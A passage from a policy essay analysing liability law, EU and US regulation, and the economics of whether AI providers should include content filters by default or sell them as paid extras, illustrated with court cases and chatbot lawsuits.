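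In *Passante v Agway Consumer Prods., Inc* (Pigott, 2009), the court let Passante pursue his claim that a loading-dock ramp was defective without a lock. It relied partly on the sales brochure for the lock, in which the manufacturer called the gap between dock and truck the "Danger Zone" and warned that trucks could move even with their wheels blocked.

AI providers that sell filters face the same difficulty, because the more strongly they warn that their models are dangerous without a filter, the more easily an injured person's lawyer can argue that they should have included one. AWS instead says that its models have built-in protections and that filters add to them, which is legally safer but gives customers less reason to buy filters.

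Three of the seven judges dissented in Passante's case. They thought the second condition required only that *some* buyers could safely do without the device in normal use. The majority asked more broadly whether the ramp would normally be used in reasonably safe conditions. The difference matters a great deal for an AI model because thousands of firms may use it for different purposes.

New York's highest court returned to the subject after Elias Fasolas died in a rented loader, a small vehicle for moving earth. A tree came through the open front of the cab and crushed him. The manufacturer, Bobcat, sold a kit with a strong plastic door for $800 to $1,000, about 4% of the loader's $22,000 price, but the rental company hadn't bought it. A jury awarded $1 million and assigned half the fault to the rental company and a quarter each to Bobcat and its distributor.

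In *Fasolas v. Bobcat of New York, Inc.* (2019), Chief Judge DiFiore ordered a new trial for Bobcat and its distributor. The trial judge had told the jury to consider whether the loader was safe enough for the rental market, and the lower courts had held that Scarangella's three conditions couldn't protect a manufacturer that sold to a rental company. DiFiore rejected both ideas. She reasoned that a rental company might know its customers well enough to weigh the risks, and that the conditions didn't require the buyer itself to be in danger. She didn't decide whether Bobcat had met the conditions.

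Judge Rivera dissented, arguing that the decision belonged to the person who would use the machine or control its use. A homeowner who rents a loader for a weekend is poorly placed to judge whether it needs a door. Rivera also noted testimony suggesting that the rental company's staff learned what the door was for only after the accident. Bobcat's distributor had gone through a 20-item checklist with them, but the list did not name the door.

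### A bank and a two-person firm

Suppose a bank and a two-person firm each build a chatbot on the same model from Amazon Bedrock and leave Amazon's content filter off. The bank's chatbot answers questions about accounts, while the small firm's is a companion chatbot that holds long personal conversations with its users, some of whom are lonely or very young. Suppose also that a New York court treats the model as a product.

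The bank probably meets the first condition, because its security team has read about Amazon's filter, tested it and chosen a different one. The second should be easy to meet, since a chatbot that explains bank fees isn't unreasonably dangerous without Amazon's filter. The bank also seems to meet the third, because it knows what its customers ask and can measure how well its own filter works. AWS would have a good defence if someone were injured and sued it, especially if the bank had kept a record of its decision.

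The two-person firm might not know that the filter exists. AWS publishes the price, but New York requires the buyer to be "actually aware" of the option. In a 2021 New York case, a truck owner testified that he "didn't know" he could have bought a reversing alarm, which was enough to put the first condition in dispute. AWS could reduce the problem by making customers confirm that they don't want a filter, but a box that people tick without reading might be no more convincing than the distributor's checklist.

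The firm would also struggle with the third condition. It knows its users better than AWS does, but it has no security team and may not know how often the model gives dangerous answers to someone in distress. Testing whether a filter would catch those answers could take far more conversations than two people can read.

Whether the second condition is met depends on how the court reads it. On the dissenters' reading in Passante's case, AWS could point to all the retailers that safely use the same model without a filter. A court that looked only at companion chatbots might find few normal circumstances in which going without a filter was reasonable. The correct reading isn't fully settled, and Rivera quoted the dissenters' version as if it were the court's own.

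If AWS didn't meet every condition, it would lose this defence but not necessarily the case. An injured user would still have to show that the model was unreasonably dangerous without the filter and that the lack of a filter caused the injury. Causation could be difficult to prove if the filter would have missed the harmful conversation.

New York's rule therefore gives a provider more reason to include a filter for small, inexperienced customers than for large ones. The provider could turn the filter on for everyone and let only experienced customers turn it off. Microsoft already does much the same by requiring approval to turn off its filter, and this requirement would probably help it show that customers without filters knew what they were doing.

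The bank's expertise might help AWS less in New Jersey, where a court would ask whether AWS could feasibly have included the filter without making the model unusable for its purpose. AWS could argue that no single filter suits every use, as Havir could argue about gates and guardrails. That argument would be weaker if customers could adjust the filter or switch it off, because the New Jersey court suggested that Havir's two buttons could be disabled for the rare jobs they didn't suit.

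### People who never had the choice

In all these American cases, someone other than the injured person had decided to go without the device. Scarangella and Passante were employees, and Fasolas was a customer of the rental company. Similarly, a user of the companion chatbot has probably never heard of Amazon's filter, let alone declined it.

The New York rule assumes that the buyer will take such people's safety into account. DiFiore argued that a rental company has a financial reason to do so because its customers can sue it. The bus company had less reason because workers' compensation law shielded it from direct liability to its employees. Because the manufacturer was excused too, Scarangella could not recover damages for the missing alarm from either company that had decided whether to install it.

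A small deployer may also escape most of the cost because it cannot pay. If an uninsured firm with $50,000 in the bank owed an injured user $1 million, the user would receive at most 5% of the award. The firm would have little more reason to buy a filter than if the award were $50,000. Provider liability matters most here, because the provider can both pay the award and change the default. A provider that expected to pay might include the filter or stop serving such firms.

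Someone who never used the product can sue too. New York's modern rule on strict liability goes back to *Codling v. Paglia* (1973), in which a defective car crossed the road and hit people in another car. The victim of a scam that a criminal wrote with an unfiltered model would have a much harder time winning, because the criminal chose to cause the harm and the victim may never learn which model was involved. Courts also generally don't use product liability to compensate people who have lost only money.

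### Lawsuits over AI chatbots

Two lawsuits concern missing safeguards, though neither involves a filter that a deployer declined to buy. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a mother sued the maker of a companion chatbot after her 14-year-old son died by suicide. She argued, among other things, that the app didn't check users' ages and gave them no way to exclude indecent content.

In May 2025, a federal judge in Florida allowed most of the case to continue. She treated the app as a product for claims about its design, rather than claims about the ideas its characters expressed. She also let a claim proceed against Google as the alleged maker of a component, which suggests that a supplier may face liability for a chatbot it doesn't run. This early ruling decided only whether the claims could go ahead, and the companies agreed to settle in January 2026, so no jury decided whether the app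 was defective.

By then, Character Technologies had stopped letting under-18s hold open-ended conversations with its characters. It made the change in November 2025 and, as with Boeing's alert, did so only after deaths and public criticism.

*Raine v. OpenAI* raises the different problem of detecting a risk without acting on it. The parents of a 16-year-old filed the suit in California in August 2025 after his suicide. According to the complaint, OpenAI's automated system flagged 377 of his messages for self-harm, but the company did not end the conversations. OpenAI denied responsibility, saying that ChatGPT had directed him to seek help more than 100 times and that he had broken its terms of use. If the complaint is right, OpenAI had already paid for the detection but lacked a rule about what to do next. A deployer that uses OpenAI's free moderation model could make the same mistake if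 it didn't act on the scores.

No published decision seems to apply Scarangella's conditions to an AI filter. The companion chatbot cases are closer to Bexiga's, since users had no safer version to decline.

### The EU's new rules

The EU's revised Product Liability Directive removes much of the doubt about whether software is a product. It covers software, including AI systems, whether customers install it or use it over the internet. The software's developer counts as a manufacturer and can be liable even if it wasn't careless. The Directive applies to products put on the market from 9 December 2026, and older products stay under the 1985 rules.

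Under the Directive, a product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts must consider how people can be expected to use the product and the needs of its intended users. The two-person firm would therefore find it hard to argue that a companion chatbot for lonely people needs no more protection than one that answers questions about deliveries.

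The firm would count as the manufacturer of the chatbot, and the model would be a component. If a defect in the model made the chatbot defective, the injured user could claim from both the firm and the model's manufacturer. Neither could use a contract to escape liability to the user.

The Directive has no direct equivalent of Scarangella's exception for a knowledgeable buyer, but a component's manufacturer can defend itself by showing that the defect came from the design of the finished product. A model provider would probably argue that leaving the filter off was the deployer's design choice. That argument would be more persuasive if the provider had clearly offered the filter and explained when a deployer would need it, so some of the facts that matter in New York would also matter under the Directive.

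Under another provision, a product isn't defective merely because a better one exists, so selling a safer premium version doesn't by itself show that the basic version is defective. A further provision says that if a product's whole purpose is to prevent harm, courts must take its failure to do so into account. A company that sells a filter could therefore face claims over the filter's failure that a company selling only the model would not face.

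The rules also help people who have trouble proving what happened. A court can order a company to disclose relevant evidence, and can presume that the product was defective if the company refuses. But the company only has to disclose evidence it has, so a small firm whose plan doesn't include logs may have nothing to disclose. A court can still presume a defect if the technology makes proof excessively difficult and a defect seems likely.

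The Directive does not cover free and open-source software that its developer supplies outside any commercial activity. A hobbyist who publishes a model would probably qualify for this exemption. Amazon would have more difficulty claiming it for Ergo, because Amazon restricts who can host the model and earns money from running it. A company that builds a free model into a commercial chatbot is responsible for the chatbot even if the model's developer is exempt.

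The Directive lets individuals claim for death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, some property damage, and the loss of personal data files. A user seriously harmed by the companion chatbot could therefore have a claim. The Directive does not cover purely financial losses, such as money lost to an AI-written scam, so the new rules give a provider no additional reason to include a filter for that kind of external harm.

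## Rules that would make safeguards standard, and what they would cost

Most AI laws in the EU and the United States let a provider charge for a content filter and leave it off by default. The clearest exception is an EU ban that took effect on 2 December 2026. It covers AI systems that can easily produce child sexual abuse material, or sexual images of real people without their consent, unless the supplier has adequate safeguards in place. Other laws mostly require firms to assess risks, publish plans or keep records.

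### The EU AI Act's duties on models

"Provider" has a narrower meaning in the EU AI Act than in the earlier sections. The Act's duties on general-purpose models fall on the firm that developed the model, so when AWS rents out Gemma, Google has those duties even though AWS sells the filter. A retailer that builds a chatbot and offers it under its own name counts as the provider of an AI system and has separate duties.

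The duties on models have applied since August 2025, and the EU's AI Office gained the power to enforce them a year later. According to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026), every developer of a general-purpose model must document it, share information with authorities or firms that build on it, adopt a copyright policy and summarise its training data, but none of these duties requires a filter. Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026) says some documentation duties don't apply to open-source models unless they pose a "systemic risk", and developers of models released before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

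The EU AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risks if its training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. Developers of such models must assess and reduce these risks, which include help with biological weapons, major cyberattacks and loss of control over AI. A model as small as Gemma 4 E2B almost certainly falls below the threshold. Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) puts the maximum fine for model developers at €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

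Developers can show that they meet the systemic-risk duties by following a voluntary Code of Practice. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Mistral AI and OpenAI among the signatories. The code's *Safety & Security Chapter* includes filtering and offering tools for others to use among its examples of suitable safeguards. A developer could therefore count an optional, paid filter as part of its effort to meet those duties.

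A developer that sold a filter as an add-on could hardly rely on that filter alone, because someone who wanted help with a biological weapon would not buy it. The code calls for safeguards that withstand deliberate attack, and for a safety margin that allows for someone deactivating them.

The code also makes it harder for developers to hide a cheaper, less safe version from the regulator. They must tell the AI Office how safeguards and risks differ between the versions they sell, and give some outside testers free access to the version with the fewest safeguards. Customers don't necessarily see any of this. The European Commission explains that the AI Office's first tool of choice is technical discussion with developers, so the office would probably question a developer about a cheap version with weak safeguards before fining the developer.

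The EU AI Act has stricter rules for high-risk uses, such as choosing between job applicants, and these rules require automatic logs. A firm covered by them couldn't use a plan that left logs out. But according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*, the EU has postponed most of these rules from August 2026 to December 2027, mainly because the technical standards weren't ready.

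### The EU's ban on systems without safeguards

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) introduced the new ban. A supplier breaks it by selling a system intended to make the forbidden material, or one that lacks "reasonable and adequate" safeguards and foreseeably and repeatably produces such material without significant technical changes. The examples of safeguards in the regulation's introduction include refusal training, prompt guardrails, filters and abuse detection.

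Suppose a small firm builds a photo-editing app on a hosted image model and declines the host's paid filter. If users can easily use the app to undress people in photographs, the firm is supplying a banned system. The host's offer of a filter wouldn't change that, because the app doesn't have one. A paywall like Grok's wouldn't be enough either, since subscribers could still make the images.

It is less clear when the host or the model's developer would also be responsible, because the ban covers AI systems and a model is only a component of a system. In *Next Stop on the Digital Omnibus*, the law firm Paul, Weiss warns that the ban reaches suppliers of general-purpose generative AI, and advises developers of image, video and audio models to prioritise filtering training data and checking inputs and outputs.

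Firms also have to work out what "adequate" means. The regulation refers to state-of-the-art measures that demonstrably prevent the material or sufficiently reduce the chance of it. Latvia's central bank, Latvijas Banka, points out that the Commission's 2025 guidelines on banned practices don't cover the new ban.

AlgorithmWatch's *Perspectives on Article 5 AI Omnibus* (2026), written before the EU adopted the text, warned that the ban could go too far for open-source AI. The advocacy group wanted protection for developers who take reasonable precautions but whose models other people misuse. The final text partly provides this, because it considers what a system does without significant technical changes and takes open-source release into account when judging how a developer should respond to misuse. The developer of an open-weight image model therefore has to rely mainly on clean training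 data and trained refusals, since it can't keep a filter running on other people's computers.

### Rules and advice on security features

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act is closer to a general rule about defaults. From December 2027, makers of most software and connected devices sold in the EU must supply them with secure default settings and provide free security updates. Products must also record security-related activity and let users opt out of this. Business customers buying a tailor-made product can agree to different terms on defaults and updates.

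However, that law only protects products from attackers, so a filter that stops a chatbot from writing hate speech or scams could probably stay optional. The law also mostly leaves out services that run entirely on a provider's servers, such as Bedrock, and software that developers share outside any commercial activity.

American security agencies go further on price, but they offer only advice. CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, and partners from a dozen other countries first issued *Shifting the Balance of Cybersecurity Risk* in 2023. In it, they urge software makers to include security features in the basic product, as carmakers include seat belts. They also want software makers to provide logs free and on by default, and to promise publicly never to charge for security or privacy features. They say the advice applies to AI models too.

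They also answer two common defences of charging extra. The first is that few customers ask for these features, but customers won't ask for a feature they don't understand. The second is that the features cost money to maintain, but so does every feature, and few software makers charge extra for keeping data intact.

By this standard, OpenAI and Anthropic do well to include single sign-on in their cheaper team plans but fall short by reserving audit logs for Enterprise. AWS also seems to go against the advice by charging for its detector of attacks on the model. The advice mostly doesn't apply to a filter for abusive language, because the guide is about malicious cyber activity. CISA's *Secure by Design Pledge*, which asks firms to commit to similar practices, is voluntary and not legally binding.

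### American laws and bills

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires the largest AI developers to publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks, follow it and report serious incidents. It doesn't specify which safeguards the plan must contain. A developer could sell a filter as an extra unless it had promised in its plan to include the filter.

California's SB 243 requires companies that operate companion chatbots to refer users at risk to crisis services and to have a procedure for stopping the chatbot from producing content about suicide or self-harm. The law excludes bots used only for customer service, so it covers the two-person firm with the companion chatbot but not the retailer. The firm could start with Microsoft's default filter, which covers self-harm, but on Bedrock it would have to set up a safeguard. The model provider can still sell that protection separately.

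SB 243 puts the duty on the deployer. Laufer and colleagues found that a weak rule of this kind can lead a provider to do less on safety.

Members of Congress have made three larger proposals, none of which had become law by early December 2026. According to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026), each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. Senator Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before release. The draft SAFE AI Act would make developers liable when their models take unintended actions against third parties. These proposals would bind developers. Whether an optional filter satisfied them would depend largely on what the regulator tested. A filter sold separately would do little to help a developer comply if the regulator tested the model without it.

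| Rule | Whom it mainly binds | Would a paid filter that is off by default be enough? |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, ordinary general-purpose models | Model developers | Yes, because no filter is required |
| EU AI Act, models with systemic risk | Developers of the most advanced models | Only alongside other safeguards |
| EU ban on sexual deepfakes and child abuse material | Firms that supply AI systems | No, if the system isn't adequately protected without it |
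| Cyber Resilience Act | Makers of software and devices | Probably for harmful content, but not for basic security |
| SB 53 | The largest developers | Yes, unless the developer's plan promises more |
| SB 243 | Operators of companion chatbots | The provider can sell it, but the operator needs working protection |
| CISA's advice | Nobody | Not for security features |

### Turning filters on by default

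A law could require hosts to turn on a basic filter for every new customer and record each decision to turn it off. The law's effect would depend on whether customers saved money by turning the filter off. In the example of the hundred customers, suppose the provider turned the safeguard on and added 5 to each bill. The 70 who value it at 0.50 would turn it off if they noticed the charge, and the provider would in effect be selling it separately again.

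If the price were the same with or without the safeguard, the 70 would have no reason to turn it off. Only customers whose work it hampered would do so. The provider would be 170 worse off than if it sold the safeguard separately, but it would keep serving everyone as long as it made a good profit on the model.

If the model cost 8 to run, the profit would be thinner, and the provider would do better to charge everyone 15 and lose the 70 customers. If those customers gave up on AI, they would cause no further harm. But if they moved to an unfiltered host that the law didn't cover, they would cause the same harm of 210 as before, and the law would have moved 140 of profit to that host without protecting anyone new.

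At current prices, a mandate would raise costs by the largest percentage for the cheapest models. AWS's content filter would raise the cost of the retailer's chatbot from $23 to about $347 a month on Gemma 4 E2B, but would add less than 4% on GPT-5.6 Sol. With a filter at Google Cloud's price, the Gemma chatbot would cost about $54 a month, so a host that had to include a filter would have a good reason to find a cheap one.

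A host might also choose a bad filter. If a law required only "a filter", a keyword filter like the one Phoeniqs uses would satisfy it and cost almost nothing. A law could instead require a minimum accuracy, but someone would have to run the tests, and a large host can afford them more easily than a small one.

Over-blocking is a good reason to allow opt-outs. With the error rates used earlier, a filter would block about 7,200 harmless messages a month from the retailer's shoppers. But some customers will opt out without thinking. CISA suggests repeating the warning, like a car's seat belt chime, though administrators who get too many warnings may start ignoring them.

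A default-on rule could cover any open-weight model that a host rents out. For copies that people run on their own computers, the rule could only require developers to include a filter in their standard download instructions, and users could skip that step.

### A free minimum with paid extras

A law could instead require providers to include a basic safeguard at no separate charge and let them sell better ones, which is roughly how Microsoft now offers its logs.

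Suppose a basic safeguard costs the provider 0.30 per customer and reduces the harm from 3 to 1. It is worth 0.20 to each of the 70 and 1 to each of the 30. The provider includes it and raises everyone's price by 0.20, then sells the full version to the 30 for another 4.

| Arrangement | Provider's gain from safeguards | Harm prevented | Total net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full safeguard sold separately | 120 | 90 | 210 |
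| Basic safeguard for all, full version sold as an upgrade | 89 | 230 | 343 |
| Full safeguard for all | −50 | 300 | 385 |

Including the basic safeguard brings most of the benefit of including the full one, but costs the provider 31 rather than 170. The provider should therefore be less likely to raise prices sharply, drop customers or fight the law.

The provider would still want to keep the free version weak. If it were worth 3 to the banks and hospitals instead of 1, they would pay only 2 for the upgrade, and the provider would earn 60 less. So a law should probably define the minimum safeguards by whom they protect. A basic check for scams and threats does little for a bank's auditors, so the provider can include it in the free version without losing many upgrade sales. Support for 60 languages or ten years of logs can stay in the premium version.

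Some features will be hard to assign to either the required minimum or the paid upgrade. Resilient Cyber's *Secure-by-Design (and Demand)*, a newsletter for security professionals, predicts continuing arguments over how much default security is enough and what firms can reasonably charge for. I think a short log for investigating accidents clearly belongs in the minimum and a dashboard for studying that log clearly belongs in the upgrade.

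Like a default-on rule, this one would reach only companies that host models. The developer of a downloadable model could include a free guard model with it, but couldn't pay for the computing needed to run the guard model.

### Selling filters at cost

If providers had to sell filters at cost, they would no longer profit from leaving them out of the basic product. But in the main example, the 70 would refuse the safeguard even at cost, so the law would move 120 from the provider to banks and hospitals without protecting anyone new.

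It would prevent much more harm, 300 instead of 90, if the 70 valued the safeguard at more than its cost. So this remedy works better for safeguards that customers want but find overpriced, such as logs, than for filters that mainly protect strangers.

A regulator would also need to know what a filter costs to run, which a price list doesn't show. A provider could report high costs or recover the lost profit through the price of the model. AWS cut its filter price by 80% without such a law, and a provider that had to pass on every saving would have less reason to make its filter cheaper to run.

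Price controls could hurt rivals too. A small company that sells only filters has to fund its research from filter sales, while a cloud giant can use revenue from its other products. Because guard models are already free to download, price controls would do little for people who run open-weight models themselves.

### Showing the price with safeguards included

A lighter rule would require hosts to list each model's price with a standard filter included. This could change how models compare on price. The retailer's chatbot costs 16 times as much on GPT-5.6 Luna as on Gemma 4 E2B without a filter, but only twice as much with AWS's content filter. A customer who planned to use a filter might decide that Luna was worth the difference, and hosts would have a reason to compete on the combined price.

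But disclosure mainly helps customers who want a filter and overlook its cost. It gives the 70 no new reason to buy one, and may show them how much they save without it. A combined price can also make a poor filter look like a bargain, unless hosts publish test results next to the price.

Lawmakers could extend the rule to safety practices, as California has with SB 53. The essay *How valuable are weak AI safety regulations?* warns that requiring firms to publish and follow safety plans may lead them to write weak ones, since a firm that promises little is unlikely to break its promise.

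The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can already act against deceptive claims. In October 2026, it confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI over possible violations of consumer protection law. It reportedly wanted documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies (CBS News, *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*, 2026). The subpoenas show that a company may have to back up what it tells customers about its safeguards, though they don't prove that either company misled anyone.

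Rules against deceptive marketing give a provider a reason not to advertise a model as safe when the safety depends on an extra the customer hasn't bought. They don't give it a reason to include the extra, because a provider that says plainly that the extra is optional isn't deceiving anybody. Disclosure rules can also cover the download pages of open-weight models, but anyone who passes on a copy may leave the warning out.

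### Using government contracts

Governments can also set conditions for what they buy, but this is unlikely to achieve much if they only ask for safeguards in their own version. Large public bodies often pay for safeguards already, as the State Department did, and a provider can sell them a special package without changing the product for everyone else.

A government could instead buy only from providers that include basic safeguards for all their customers. In the main example, the provider earns 170 more by selling the safeguard separately, so it would include the safeguard by default to keep any government contract that earned it more than 170 in profit. But a small provider that could not win government contracts anyway would have no reason to change.

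Such conditions can easily disappear, as a recent American example shows. The Biden administration required firms that sold software to the government to sign a form saying that they followed secure development practices. In January 2026, the White House budget director withdrew the requirement in *Adopting a Risk-based Approach to Software and Hardware Security* (Vought, 2026). He called it "unproven and burdensome" and argued that it had put compliance ahead of real investment in security. The Trump administration had already dropped a plan to write the form into the government's purchasing rules (Crowell & Moring, *Software De-Simplified*).

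Agencies may still ask for the form or set their own conditions. Lipner, who heads an industry group for software security, argues in *Changing the Landscape for Software Security Attestation* that if each agency wants something different, suppliers will spend time on paperwork that they could have spent making software safer. Purchasing rules can also protect the incumbents they are meant to discipline, because large suppliers can spread the paperwork over more sales.

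Purchasing rules can cover open-weight models better than most laws can. An agency that runs a model on its own computers can require its contractor to install a filter and keep logs, although this protects only the agency's users.

### Subsidising open tools

Governments could pay for filters that anyone can use. If the safeguard costs 1 and the 70 customers value it at 0.50, a subsidy of 0.50 would persuade them to buy it. Offering the subsidy to all 100 customers would cost 50 and prevent another 210 in harm.

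Setup costs can make the subsidy cost more than the harm it prevents. If each customer also had to spend 2 on setup, the subsidy would have to be 2.50. The government would spend 250 to prevent 210 of harm, and 75 of that 250 would go to customers who would have bought the filter anyway. It would do better to pay the host to connect the filter once for everybody.

Good guard models are already free, so public money would probably help more if it paid for hosting and independent accuracy tests. A public laboratory could collect test messages that a retailer can't, and publish the results for every small firm to use.

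This remedy helps most with open-weight models, because people can download the filter along with the model, although nobody has to run it. A scammer can also download a public filter and rewrite a message until it passes, so the laboratory would have to keep some of its test messages secret and update the filter often. If the money ran out, small firms might rely on an old filter that scammers knew how to get around.

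### The case against new rules

Companies already provide many safeguards that no rule requires. OpenAI's moderation model is free, Mistral's became free, and Microsoft turns a filter on by default. There is also little evidence on how much harm optional filters would have prevented. A government that requires safeguards now could impose large costs on others to fix a problem whose size nobody has measured.

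Technology may also change faster than the law. A rule written around filters could force customers to pay for them even if trained refusals became good enough for most uses, as Google says they already are. The EU had to postpone its high-risk rules because firms lacked the standards they needed to comply.

Strict rules can also shrink the market. In *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, strict minimum safety levels cut profits, which could slow adoption or drive the provider out. Large companies can usually survive lower profits better than small ones. The EU eases some duties for smaller firms, but this weakens protection if scammers can use those firms' models instead.

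A weak rule may be no safer politically. *How valuable are weak AI safety regulations?* finds inconclusive evidence on whether modest laws lead to stronger ones or make people feel the problem has been dealt with. The paper still supports weak rules, mainly because they can make it easier to spot dangers and regulate later.

These objections are strongest against a broad mandate for expensive filters. They are weaker against a rule that hosts turn on a cheap minimum safeguard by default for every customer, with a free, recorded opt-out. Hosts already have the software, customers who find that it blocks too much could opt out, and the law could specify the result and let hosts choose the method. The rule would still not cover downloaded models, for which trained refusals and rules against particular uses matter more.

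Before choosing a minimum, a government could require large hosts to publish how many customers use a filter, loosen it or turn it off. CISA already encourages software makers to publish how many customers use stronger logins. The hosts probably have the data, so publishing it would cost them little, and the figures would show whether the default makes enough difference to justify a law.
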